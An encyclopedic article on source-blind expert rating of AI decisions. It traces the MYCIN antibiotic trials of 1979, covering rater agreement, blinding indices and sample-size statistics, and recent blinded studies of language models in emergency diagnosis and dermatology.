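# Source-Blind Expert Judging of AI Decisions

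## What source-blind expert judging is

Source-blind expert judging is a way of measuring how good an AI system's decisions are. Professionals in the field rate a set of decisions, some made by people and some by the system, without knowing which are which. Researchers use the method most in medicine, but also in law and other skilled work.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) used source-blind judging to compare human prescribers with MYCIN, a Stanford program that recommended antibiotics. One patient had meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord. The cause was tuberculosis, but doctors often have to start treating meningitis before the laboratory has identified the organism. The researchers gave a written summary of the case to MYCIN, five infectious-disease professors at Stanford, a research fellow, a hospital resident and a medical student,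 and each proposed a treatment. The researchers added the treatment the patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions. Eight specialists from other institutions read the summary and the ten prescriptions, unsigned and in random order, and marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know that one of the prescribers was a program. The researchers did the same for nine more patients, and MYCIN's prescriptions earned a higher approval rate than any human's.

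In a source-blind judging study, the evaluators are the specialists who rate the decisions, and the comparators are the people whose decisions are rated alongside the AI's.

### Two meanings of a correct answer

Asking experts is an indirect way to find out whether a decision was right, and a direct way is usually better where one exists. For example, biopsies can establish whether a new blood test for liver disease works. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter on the lessons of the MYCIN project, Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984) point out that when a program gives advice, "correct" can mean either what eventually turns out to be true or what a human expert would say given the same information as the program.

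Later findings and outcomes were a poor standard for judging MYCIN's advice. If the program recommended drugs against the four most likely bacteria and the laboratory then grew a fifth, so rare that none of the experts expected it, it would be hard to call the advice wrong. The patient's recovery is also a poor guide, since some patients die under the best available treatment and others get well on the wrong antibiotic. Yu and colleagues did report whether each prescription would have worked against the organism that the laboratory later found, but a doctor can pass that test by giving everyone several broad-spectrum antibiotics, which leads to side effects and further infections.

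Buchanan and Shortliffe settled for counting MYCIN as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if both later proved mistaken. That is a reasonable way to judge a decision made under uncertainty, but a program that made better decisions than the experts could lose marks wherever it disagreed with them.

Some studies combine blind rating with an independent standard, which is a measure of the right decision that does not depend on the evaluators' opinion, such as a confirmed diagnosis. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1 model on real emergency patients. Two physicians read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and wrote down the final diagnosis. The same two physicians then scored unsigned lists of possible diagnoses by how close each list came to that diagnosis. Scoring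 closeness still requires judgment, so blinding still matters, but the scores depend much less on the evaluators' taste than in the MYCIN study.

### Setting up the comparison

The cases should preferably be chosen by someone with no stake in the result. For the MYCIN study, a physician who did not know how the program worked picked ten difficult cases from hospital records, with quotas so that tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis all appeared. Brodeur and colleagues instead drew 80 patients at random from two weeks of emergency admissions at a Boston hospital. A random draw shows how a machine does on routine cases, while a hand-picked set tests it on a wider range, though experts probably agree less about hard cases than about routine ones. If the cases have been published, they may also be in a language model's training data. To check for this, Brodeur and colleagues ran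 a separate experiment on published cases, comparing the model's accuracy on cases from before and after its training data ended, and found no significant difference.

Human and machine work from the same information. MYCIN received only the case summaries, and so did the clinicians, although they could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. In the Boston study, the models and two internists saw the same extracts from the record at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's assessment, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. This makes the comparison fair in one way but less fair in another, because doctors working on paper can't see and hear the patient as they would at the bedside, while a text-only program loses nothing.

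An AI's approval rate means very little without approval rates for human experts to compare it with. MYCIN's developers had wanted a 90% approval rate and were disappointed by about 75% in two earlier unblinded studies, until they learned how often specialists approve of one another. It also helps to include people of unequal skill in the comparison, as Yu and colleagues did with a group ranging from professors to a student. If the evaluators had rated the student as highly as the professors, there would have been little reason to trust their other ratings.

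Next, the researchers remove whatever might identify the source. A standard format was enough for MYCIN. Language models take more work because their answers differ from a doctor's notes in length, layout and phrasing. Brodeur and colleagues extracted the individual diagnoses from each answer, used a second language model to spell out abbreviations (so that "PE" became "pulmonary embolism"), and cut every list to its top five. An emergency physician compared 100 of the rewritten lists with the originals and found that 99 had kept their meaning. The other had become a list of follow-up tests, and the team corrected it by hand. *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (2026), which compared models only with one another, removed stock opening and closing phrases and reference lists from the models' answers.

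Blinding sometimes requires showing judges less than the AI can produce. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (He, Kwan and colleagues, 2023) tested a program that measures how much of its blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The program could have traced the heart's outline through every beat of an ultrasound recording, but a human sonographer does not do that, so the researchers showed the cardiologists only one traced beat. Judges can rate only what remains after blinding. If they see just a list of five diagnoses, for example, they can't rate the reasoning behind it.

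The evaluators then see the answers in random order, so that neither position nor fatigue favours one side and nobody can identify the machine's answer by its position. Yu and colleagues also asked each evaluator to write down their own treatment before looking at the ten prescriptions, but had no way to enforce this. Buchanan and Shortliffe suspected that the list had influenced some of the evaluators' own choices.

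### Three ways to give a rating

Evaluators can say whether a decision is acceptable, score it on a numerical scale, or choose between two answers.

The MYCIN study used the acceptable-or-not format, since its analysis merged "equivalent" with "acceptable alternative". This format comes closest to the practical question of whether a colleague would let the decision stand, but it does not separate excellent decisions from passable ones.

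In principle, a numerical scale makes different evaluators' ratings comparable. The Boston evaluators used the Bond score, which runs from zero, for a list with nothing close to the true diagnosis, to five, for a list that contains it. Five-point scales are the most common kind in health care. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people rated language models' answers, and 24 of them used a five-point scale. But one evaluator's four may be another's three, and some of the studies reported that evaluators had difficulty telling neighbouring points apart.

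In a forced choice, the evaluator sees two answers to the same case and picks the better one. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) showed emergency physicians pairs of one-sentence patient summaries from 99 visits, one written by a model and one by a physician. The evaluators said which they preferred overall and also rated accuracy, completeness and usefulness. People generally find comparing answers easier than scoring them, but a preference doesn't show whether both answers were good or both were dangerous.

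Forced choices produce a win rate, the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer one side's answer. This figure depends on how researchers count ties. If evaluators prefer the machine in 45 of 100 comparisons, prefer the human in 35, and call 20 a tie, the machine's win rate is 45% when ties count as non-wins, 55% when each tie counts as half a win, and 56% when ties are dropped. The machine appears to lose under the first rule and win under the other two, so researchers need to state their rule for ties alongside the win rate.

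### Checking whether the blinding held

Evaluators may still work out who made a decision when the source is hidden. Researchers can check for this by asking evaluators to guess the source of each decision, with "can't tell" as a permitted answer, but they often skip this step. According to *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, a 2024 paper on medical trials in general, most trials never measure the quality of their blinding.

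In the heart trial by He and colleagues, the cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32.3% of the recordings and wrongly for 24.2%, and were unsure about the other 43.4%. A common way to summarise such answers is Bang's blinding index. For each group, it is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones:

Bang's index = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all answers, including "can't tell"

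A blinding index of 0 means right and wrong guesses balance, and 1 means everyone guessed right. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) gives the full counts for the trial. Of the 1,740 recordings that the AI measured, cardiologists attributed 557 to the AI and 427 to a sonographer, so the index was (557 − 427) ÷ 1,740, or about 0.07. For the recordings that sonographers measured, it was 0.09. As a rule of thumb, an index between −0.2 and 0.2 indicates good blinding.

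How an index treats "can't tell" answers can reverse the verdict, however. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues give an invented trial in which, in each group of 100, 15 people guess right, nobody guesses wrong, and 85 don't know. Bang's index is 0.15, which is a pass. The older James index counts "don't know" answers heavily toward success and is 0.85, where 1 is perfect. A newer index leaves those answers out, and because everyone who guessed was right, its result is complete failure.

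That example is realistic. In the journal version of the Boston study, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) report that one evaluator identified the source correctly for 15.2% of the lists and answered "can't tell" for 83.6%. The other was right for 3.1% and answered "can't tell" for 94.4%. The paper concludes that the blinding was successful. But if these are shares of all the lists, as they appear to be, the first evaluator guessed on about one list in six and was nearly always right. The second guessed on far fewer and was right only slightly more than half the time. So the blinding mostly worked, but one of the two evaluators still seems to have recognised the source of some lists. Some "can't tell" answers may also conceal suspicions. *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes*, a 2012 paper on imperfectly blinded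 trials, relays the worry that people choose that answer to appear balanced, and not because they have no idea.

### Which is better, and which is the machine?

Source-blind expert judging is meant to find out which decision is better, and guessing the source is only a check on the method. People often confuse the two, probably because the guessing game is much more famous. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a human and a machine and tries to work out which is the machine. The messages are typed so that tone of voice gives no help, which is also a form of blinding, but the game doesn't test whose decisions are better.

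Judging whether a machine passes for human and judging whether its answers are good can reward opposite behaviour. In one of Turing's specimen answers, the respondent takes about thirty seconds over an addition and gets it wrong by a hundred. A machine that answered like that would do well at passing for human but badly with an evaluator who checked the sum. A machine may also be easy to spot because its work is better than a person's. There is a separate dispute over whether passing for human is a sensible standard.

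*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025) describes CaBot, an AI system that writes out its reasoning about difficult published cases. Five internists read CaBot's text and a human expert's text on each of 31 cases and guessed who or what had written each text. They were right for 16 of the 62 texts, or 26%.

Random guessing would have got about half of them right. Doctors who do that much worse than chance have noticed a difference between the texts but drawn the wrong conclusion about which is human. One of them credited CaBot with "human speech patterns" and found "AI speech patterns" in the physician's text. On a subset of the cases, the doctors also rated quality, still blind, and rated CaBot's texts higher, so perhaps they assumed that the better text must be the human one. The order of the questions is a weakness here, because the doctors guessed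 the source before rating quality and their guesses could have influenced their ratings. He and colleagues asked their cardiologists to guess only after they had finished with each recording.

### What can go wrong

Experts judge blind because knowing the source can change their ratings. In the earlier MYCIN studies, the evaluators knew they were assessing a program, and one objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", which is as much an objection to computers as to the prescription. Similarly, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) reports that physicians rated a language model's answers as less accurate and less complete when they could see the source. This was a small side experiment in which three physicians rated labelled answers and six others rated blind. Psychologists have tested algorithm aversion, the tendency to mark advice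 down because a machine gave it, on much larger groups.

Blinding fails to remove this bias when features of an answer let an evaluator work out its source, a problem called leakage. Style can also distort ratings without leakage. An evaluator who doesn't know the source may still give a longer or more polished answer a higher score, and asking evaluators to guess the source won't detect this effect.

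The evaluators may also be wrong. Two randomly paired MYCIN evaluators agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59% of the time, when chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. Evaluators sometimes even rejected a treatment identical to the one they had just recommended. The two Boston evaluators gave the same score to 54% of the lists. Exact agreement is harder on their six-point scale than on a yes-or-no question, but they still disagreed on nearly half the lists. Most of the panels that Yang and colleagues reviewed had five members or fewer, so one eccentric evaluator can change the result. A larger panel would reduce that evaluator's influence but wouldn't correct a mistake that the whole profession shares. To find such a mistake, a study needs an independent standard.

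## The MYCIN trials of the 1970s

MYCIN's developers evaluated the program three times and hid the source of its advice only in the third study. By 1973 they had run about a hundred cases of bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) through the program, revising its rules whenever a case exposed a problem. The physicians on the project found its recommendations more and more convincing. But they were insiders, and critics had already faulted many medical computing projects for offering little more than praise as evidence, so the group wanted a formal test.

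### Two unblinded studies

Edward Shortliffe, one of MYCIN's developers, ran the first study for his 1974 dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows from Stanford's infectious-disease division reviewed 15 cases. Each ran the first case through MYCIN to see how the program worked, then read printouts of its questions and advice for the other 14. They judged whether MYCIN had been right to recommend treatment at all, whether it had identified the organisms that mattered, and whether the drugs it recommended would cover them. A majority of the evaluators approved of the advice in just under 75% of cases.

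The evaluators complained that they couldn't get a feel for a patient from a typescript of questions and answers, and they wondered how the program could. Another objection was that the evaluators worked in the same place as the program's developers. Prescribing habits and bacterial drug resistance vary by region, so approval at Stanford might not carry over to a hospital elsewhere.

For the second study, in the mid-1970s, the team recruited ten specialists, half of them from outside Stanford. Instead of printouts, the specialists received copies of 15 patients' charts, ending at the point where someone had to choose a treatment. The team also paid them a small fee, but some still took more than a year to return their forms. MYCIN's rules for bacteremia had improved considerably since the first study, but approval was again about 75%.

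One possible explanation was that the evaluators held a computer to a stricter standard than they would a colleague. In both studies they knew that a program had produced the advice, and according to *The Problem of Evaluation*, some comments in the second study reflected views about the proper role of computers in medicine. The evaluator who doubted that the computer could sense the severity of a patient's illness added, "You'd have to see a patient like this in order to judge," but the evaluator was working from a chart and hadn't seen the patient either.

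The other explanation was that specialists disagree so often that nobody could score much above 75%. Neither study could distinguish between the two explanations, because no human's advice had gone through the same process. *Biomedical Knowledge Engineering and Infectious Diseases* (Cohen, 1977), a grant application, proposed giving a panel of experts several cases and asking for their opinions of MYCIN's recommendations and of one another's. Cohen, who led the project, partly wanted to find out whether experts who worked with the program would come to agree with each other more. But having the panel members rate one another would also show how much approval a human expert can expect.

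### The blinded trial

*Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, reported the third study. The study switched from bacteremia to meningitis and drew its ten patients from a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. Among the human prescribers, the resident and the student had each just finished six weeks in infectious diseases, and three of the five faculty members would have qualified as evaluators. Prescribers could request laboratory tests instead of giving an antibiotic.

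The eight outside evaluators had all published clinical reports on meningitis. Each rated all 100 prescriptions, presented in a standard format and random order, for a total of 800 ratings. The form was much less demanding than the earlier ones, and the whole evaluation took less than half as long as the second study.

Yu and colleagues counted "equivalent" and "acceptable alternative" as favourable ratings. They also counted the cases in which at least five of the eight evaluators approved, and those in which the treatment would not have worked against a treatable organism the laboratory later identified.

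| Prescriber | Favourable ratings (of 80) | Cases with majority approval (of 10) | Cases with a missed treatable organism (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treating doctors | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
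| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, at 65%. The five faculty members scored between 42.5% and 62.5%, with an average of 55.5%, and the student scored lowest, at 30%. Apart from one faculty member who scored just below the resident, the humans ranked roughly by seniority, which is some evidence that the ratings measured skill.

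MYCIN's lead over the doctors who had treated the patients depends partly on the measure used. Its share of favourable ratings was 7.5 percentage points higher than theirs, but each won majority approval in seven of the ten cases. The doctors had prescribed cautiously, giving two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

The earlier figure of 75% was also the share of cases with majority approval, so it should be compared with MYCIN's 70% in the blinded study, not the 65%. The faculty members averaged only 44% on this measure. Compared with that, 75% looks quite respectable, although the second study used different patients with a different disease.

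The trials give little evidence on whether blinding removed a prejudice against computers. If evaluators had been marking MYCIN down because it was a program, its approval should have risen once they no longer knew it was one. Approval didn't rise in the blinded third study, but that study also changed the disease, the evaluators and the rating form, and the physician who picked its cases had looked for difficult ones. The suspicion that evaluators held MYCIN to a stricter standard therefore rests on their comments. Testing it properly requires an experiment that changes only the label, and psychologists later ran many of those.

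### Approved treatments and effective treatments

MYCIN's prescription did not get majority approval in three cases, and in each it was penicillin alone. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, four evaluators had also chosen penicillin, but the other four wanted to add a second antibiotic, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's prescription unacceptable. In the other two cases, caused by group B *Streptococcus* and *Listeria*, most evaluators wanted a two-drug combination.

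Penicillin would have worked against the organism in all three cases, since MYCIN's count of missed organisms is zero. This doesn't show that the evaluators were wrong, because nobody knew the organism when the decision had to be made, and a second drug protects against a wrong guess. But MYCIN lost marks in these cases over how much of that protection to give, and the specialists themselves disagreed about that.

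The form did not let evaluators say why they rejected a treatment, so "not acceptable" could mean too many drugs, too few, or the wrong ones. A later study of antibiotic prescribing, *Agreement on the prescription of antimicrobial drugs*, also asked specialists whether they agreed with a prescription, but had them explain each disagreement, for example by saying that the treatment was broader or narrower than necessary. With such explanations, Yu and colleagues could have distinguished excessive caution from dangerous gaps.

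Ranking the prescribers by missed organisms gives a quite different order from ranking them by ratings. Five of the seven misses came from a single patient with tuberculous meningitis, to whom five prescribers gave either ineffective antibiotics or nothing. Only five prescribers in the table have any misses, so all five must have missed the tuberculosis, including the two faculty members with the highest ratings. The student must therefore have made the other two misses, leaving a meningococcal case untreated and treating a fungal case with too little of a single drug.

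Faculty member 5, by contrast, had the lowest ratings of any specialist but missed nothing. This doesn't seem to be the result of prescribing everything, because Yu and colleagues describe the faculty as fairly selective in their choice of drugs. One missed diagnosis among ten patients is too little evidence to rank the prescribers, but a prescriber could overlook tuberculosis and still be rated near the top.

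MYCIN did prescribe for tuberculosis, based on the headaches and other neurological symptoms the patient had had for a week before coming to hospital. Yu and colleagues credit its systematic approach, since the program checks every risk factor it has rules for, including those for rare diseases. Even so, in what was presumably the same case, two of the eight evaluators marked MYCIN's tuberculosis drugs as unacceptable. The other six outvoted them, but a panel of only those two would have rejected a correct prescription.

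### How often the evaluators agreed

The journal's editors had made the team shorten its analysis, and several questions about the data remained. Later in 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the group, reexamined the 800 ratings in an internal memo. *The Problem of Evaluation* reproduces most of the memo.

Letsinger first looked for evaluators who contradicted themselves. In 15 ratings, an evaluator rejected a prescription identical to the one they had just recommended. In another 22, an evaluator gave different marks to identical prescriptions for the same patient. These 37 ratings were 4.6% of the 800 total. The true rate of careless ratings could be higher, because these checks can detect a contradiction only where two prescriptions match.

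The form caused part of the trouble because it showed each drug's dose as well as its name. The team included doses because it also wanted opinions on MYCIN's dosing. Evaluators were instructed to consider only the choice of drug when deciding whether a treatment was acceptable. Some apparently still rated two prescriptions differently because the doses differed, and those ratings may have been sensible as judgments of dosing.

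Disagreement between evaluators was a much bigger problem. Letsinger sorted the 100 prescriptions by how many of the eight evaluators had accepted them. He counted a prescription as generally acceptable if six or more accepted it, and as generally unacceptable if two or fewer did. The remaining 53, accepted by three to five evaluators, were undecided because neither side had a two-thirds majority. If each evaluator had rated at random, with the same overall acceptance rate, about 70 would have been undecided.

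He also took every possible pair of evaluators and counted how often the two gave the same verdict. On average they agreed on 59.1% of the prescriptions. That figure needs a correction, because two people who give verdicts at random will still agree some of the time. The usual correction is a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that evaluators agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 means that they always agree.

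To find the chance agreement, start with how often the evaluators approved. Of the 800 ratings, 428 were favourable, or 53.5%. Two evaluators who approved at random at that rate would both approve 0.535 × 0.535 = 28.6% of the time and both reject 0.465 × 0.465 = 21.6% of the time. They would therefore agree about 50.2% of the time, and kappa works out as follows:

kappa = (0.591 − 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.18

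So the evaluators covered less than a fifth of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. (Letsinger's analysis gives the prescribers' average approval as 58.5%, which doesn't match the trial's own table. With that figure, kappa would be about 0.16.)

Letsinger looked for a simple cause of the low agreement but did not find one. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly over cases and prescribers, so the team could not remove most of it by setting aside a few odd ones. Adjusting the scores of stricter evaluators would not have helped either, because pairs of evaluators with similar approval rates agreed no more often than pairs with very different ones. The last possible cause was that the evaluators belonged to rival schools of thought. Evaluators 1, 3 and 4 tended to agree with each other, as did 2 and 6, but evaluator 8 agreed with all five of them more than average, and these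 groupings explained very little of the disagreement.

The difficulty of the cases probably contributed to the lack of consensus. In six of the ten patients, a smear of the spinal fluid had shown no organisms, so doctors had to choose drugs based on the other clinical evidence. Yu and colleagues thought that a more routine set of cases would have produced more consensus.

### Why 80 ratings count as about 35

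MYCIN's 65% comes from 80 ratings, eight for each of ten prescriptions. Ratings of the same prescription tend to be similar, so these 80 provide less information than 80 independent ratings would. If the physician who chose the cases had picked one different patient, eight of the 80 ratings would have been different.

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect, which is the number of ratings that it takes to do the work of one independent rating. When every prescription receives the same number of ratings, the formula is:

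design effect = 1 + (ratings per prescription − 1) × correlation between ratings of the same prescription

Kappa is a reasonable stand-in for the correlation when ratings are yes or no. With eight ratings per prescription, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.18, or about 2.26. Dividing 80 by 2.26 gives about 35, so the 80 ratings carry roughly as much information as one rating each of 35 separate cases.

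This calculation is approximate. The kappa of 0.18 covers all ten prescribers, so part of it reflects the evaluators' shared low opinion of the student, and the kappa for MYCIN alone might be somewhat lower. The calculation also ignores that a strict evaluator is strict about all ten cases.

If the 80 ratings were independent, the 95% margin of error around MYCIN's 65% would be about 10 percentage points. With an effective sample size of 35, it is about 16 points, so the plausible range is 49% to 81%. The faculty average of 55.5% is well within that range. A direct comparison between MYCIN and the faculty is somewhat more precise because the same evaluators rated both on the same patients, but the uncertainty is still large.

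A lower kappa gives a larger effective sample, but it also makes the ratings less informative about the quality of the prescriptions. If kappa were zero, all 80 ratings would count separately, but none would reflect the quality of the prescription. Good and bad prescribers would all tend toward about 40 favourable ratings out of 80, and it would be very hard to tell them apart. If kappa were one, the eight evaluators would count as only one, but the verdict on each prescription would be clear.

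Because of the design effect, ten cases and a kappa of 0.18 limit the effective sample to about 56, however many evaluators are on the panel. Adding cases helps much more. If the team had used 40 patients and assigned two evaluators to each, every evaluator would still have read ten cases and rated 100 prescriptions. MYCIN would still have received 80 ratings, but they would have been equivalent to about 68 independent ones. However, the prescribers would have had to treat four times as many cases on paper, and a majority vote would have meant very little with only two opinions per case.

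Yu and colleagues tested whether the differences between prescribers could be due to chance and found that they probably weren't (F = 3.29 with 9 and 70 degrees of freedom, p < 0.01). The 70 degrees of freedom show that they added up each evaluator's favourable ratings for each prescriber and treated each prescriber's eight totals as separate observations. This test accounts for chance in the choice of evaluators but not in the choice of patients. The result suggests that another panel would also have found real differences between these prescribers on these ten patients.

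The result also does not mean that MYCIN was better than the faculty. The test compares all ten prescribers at once, and the student alone accounts for about half of the variation between their scores. The researchers also planned to compare prescribers two at a time with a Tukey test. Calculating from the published F value, we estimate that two prescribers had to differ by roughly 28 percentage points to pass it. The student was that far below MYCIN and the three best-rated humans, but MYCIN was only 9.5 points above the average faculty member and 22.5 above the lowest.

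The safest reading is that, on these ten patients, specialists who didn't know a program was involved approved of its prescriptions about as often as the Stanford faculty's, and probably more often than the student's. That was an impressive result for a program in 1979, and it is close to Yu and colleagues' claim that MYCIN compared favourably with the faculty.

### MYCIN against its evaluators

MYCIN had the highest score of the ten prescribers. The eight evaluators were themselves specialists in meningitis and had written down their own treatment for every case, so Letsinger scored them as well. When an evaluator's treatment matched one of the ten prescriptions, he used the other seven evaluators' ratings of that prescription to score the evaluator.

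The evaluators averaged 69.9% by this measure. Four of the eight scored higher than MYCIN, and the other four scores fell between first and eighth place among the prescribers. *The Problem of Evaluation* also states that even faculty specialists received at best 70 to 80% from other experts. No Stanford faculty member in the trial got above 62.5%, so that range seems to refer to the evaluators' scores.

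The comparison probably makes the evaluators look better than it should, because the list of ten prescriptions may have influenced their own choices, and the Stanford prescribers had no such list. Letsinger also had to leave out 9 of the evaluators' 80 treatments because they matched nothing on the list. A treatment that none of the ten prescribers had chosen might well have scored badly with the other evaluators.

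After Letsinger merged prescriptions that were the same for practical purposes, the cases averaged 4.2 distinct treatments each, and one had only two. Prescribers therefore often chose the same treatment. When MYCIN and a faculty member did so, they should have received the same ratings, so their scores could differ only because of the cases in which they chose differently.

### What the evaluators never saw

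The evaluators rated finished prescriptions without seeing the rules MYCIN had applied or the reasons a human prescriber might have given, since these would probably have revealed which prescriptions came from the program. Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, argued that researchers should examine a system's intermediate conclusions as well as its final answer. He wanted to measure the structure of its reasoning as well as its diagnostic accuracy, because the structure gives some idea of whether an approach will still work when extended to a larger field. MYCIN's field was small, so a high score on meningitis is weak evidence of how well the same method would work across the rest of medicine.

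Chandrasekaran also warned against what he called the "superhuman human" fallacy. The name would suit the MYCIN team's original target of having a majority of experts approve of the program's advice in at least 90% of cases, since nobody in the blinded trial came close to it.

The trial also started from a written summary that included the history, examination findings and laboratory results. A doctor using MYCIN on a ward would have had to collect those facts and type them in, and might have missed some. Yu and colleagues discuss a patient with several complicated medical problems, in whom purple spots on the skin were an important clue to meningococcal meningitis. They say MYCIN would have treated for the disease even if the examining doctor had missed the spots, because the patient's age and spinal fluid also suggested it. The ratings can't confirm this, since MYCIN and the human prescribers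 all worked from a summary that mentioned the spots.

Yu and colleagues wanted further studies in a clinical setting to test whether doctors would accept MYCIN and whether it would improve patients' care. Those studies never took place, because two of the project's infectious-disease specialists were leaving Stanford, money to extend the program's medical knowledge was hard to find, and the computer scientists preferred to build a new system after seeing MYCIN's technical weaknesses.

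## Blind ratings of clinical decisions by modern AI

MYCIN covered a few infections, and its developers wrote every rule by hand. Large language models can respond to a written account of almost any patient, so a comparison like the MYCIN trial is now much easier to run. Recent studies use more cases, and some ask evaluators to guess the source. But as in 1979, the evaluators usually rate AI advice that nobody has acted on.

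### Second opinions on emergency patients

The Boston emergency study by Brodeur and colleagues tested whether a model could give a better second opinion than an experienced doctor who read the same notes. OpenAI's o1, its older model GPT-4o and two internists each listed possible diagnoses at three points, from triage to admission.

At triage, the record contained only the patient's age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, an urgency score, and a nurse's note with a presumptive diagnosis. By admission, it also included scans, laboratory results, examination findings, and the treating doctors' own assessment and plan.

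The journal version analyses 76 of the 80 patients drawn. The table shows how often each list contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it (a Bond score of 4 or 5).

| | Triage | Emergency doctor's assessment | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Internist 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Internist 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

With 76 patients, each of these figures has a margin of error of roughly 9 to 11 percentage points. o1 beat the better internist by nine patients at triage but only two at admission. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two stages but not at admission. The gap probably narrowed partly because the chart at admission showed what the treating doctors thought was wrong, and anyone giving a second opinion could use that information.

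The evaluators were two other internists, both members of the research team. Their kappa was 0.51, compared with about 0.18 in the MYCIN trial. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the Boston evaluators gave scores rather than yes-or-no verdicts. Still, it is presumably easier to agree on whether a list matches a known diagnosis than on whether a prescription is acceptable.

Favouritism seems unlikely to have produced o1's lead, though it could have in theory. One evaluator correctly identified the source of 15.2% of the lists. If those lists were spread evenly, they would include about 12 of o1's 76 lists at triage, where o1 led by nine patients. To create that lead, the evaluator would have had to push most of the recognised lists over the threshold, against a diagnosis they had already written down. They would also have had to persuade a colleague who hardly ever guessed the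 source, because the two settled their disagreements by discussion.

A bigger weakness is that o1 was compared with only two doctors. Their scores differed by up to nine points, nearly as much as o1's lead over the better doctor at triage. Another pair of doctors could have made the model look considerably better or worse. The 2024 preprint by Brodeur and colleagues described o1's performance as "superhuman", a word that the journal version drops.

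In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, a post on the newsletter youcanknowthings, an emergency physician argues that the comparison doctors also came from the wrong specialty. No emergency doctor took part, and o1's advantage disappeared at admission, the stage that internists normally handle. The physician also argues that an emergency doctor's first job with a new patient is to find out whether the patient has something that could kill them, and that guessing the final diagnosis is secondary. Emergency doctors therefore deliberately fill their lists of possible diagnoses with dangerous conditions. Such a list could score badly if the patient turned out to have something milder.

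Another experiment in the same paper is relevant to this objection. It used teaching cases for which physicians had already agreed on the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. At the triage stage, o1-preview, an earlier version of the model, listed a median of 92% of these diagnoses, which was not significantly more than attending physicians or residents listed. So the evidence that the model is better at naming the final diagnosis doesn't show that it is better at spotting emergencies.

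Brodeur and colleagues accept much of this. They call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, since real emergency department decisions are mostly about urgency, immediate treatment and where to send the patient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but thought the press release went too far in claiming that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions.

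The paper's largest gaps between model and doctors come from experiments without source-blind rating. On five written cases about how to manage a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, against 34% for doctors using conventional resources. Evaluators graded only the model's answers, and the researchers compared those scores with doctors' scores from an earlier study. The blinded experiment on real patients is better evidence, and the model's lead there was much smaller. The tasks in the two experiments are too different to say how much of the larger gap is due to the lack of blinding.

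### Treatment plans rated by dermatologists and by a model

Several treatments may be reasonable for the same patient, whereas a diagnosis can turn out to be right or wrong. In *Divergent Realities*, Sengupta and Panda (2025) wrote five dermatology cases with no single correct answer. One patient was a man with psoriasis and heart disease who was reluctant to have injections, and another was a woman with acne who hoped to become pregnant soon. Ten dermatologists in India, GPT-4o and o3 (a later OpenAI reasoning model) each wrote a treatment plan for every case.

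To hide the source, the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite all 60 plans in a similar style and length, then checked that no clinical information had changed. Each dermatologist scored the other 11 plans for each case from 0 to 10, in random order and without knowing who had written them. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored all 60 plans under the same instructions.

The dermatologists scored the human plans higher on average than the AI plans (7.62 vs. 7.16), while Gemini scored the AI plans higher (7.75 vs. 6.79). Gemini ranked o3 first of the 12 authors, but the dermatologists ranked it eleventh.

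Sengupta and Panda call this a profound "evaluator effect", but the evidence for it is limited because the dermatologists' 550 scores cover only five cases. Both comparisons have a p-value of 0.0313, the smallest this test can produce with five cases. If human and AI plans were equally good, each case would be equally likely to favour either side, giving 2^5 = 32 equally likely patterns. The chance that all five cases favour the side named in advance is therefore 1/32, or 0.03125. So the p-values show that the dermatologists' average score favoured humans in every case and Gemini's favoured the AI in every case.

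The test is also one-sided, so it counts only differences in a direction chosen beforehand. The two results point in opposite directions. A two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.0625 for each, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

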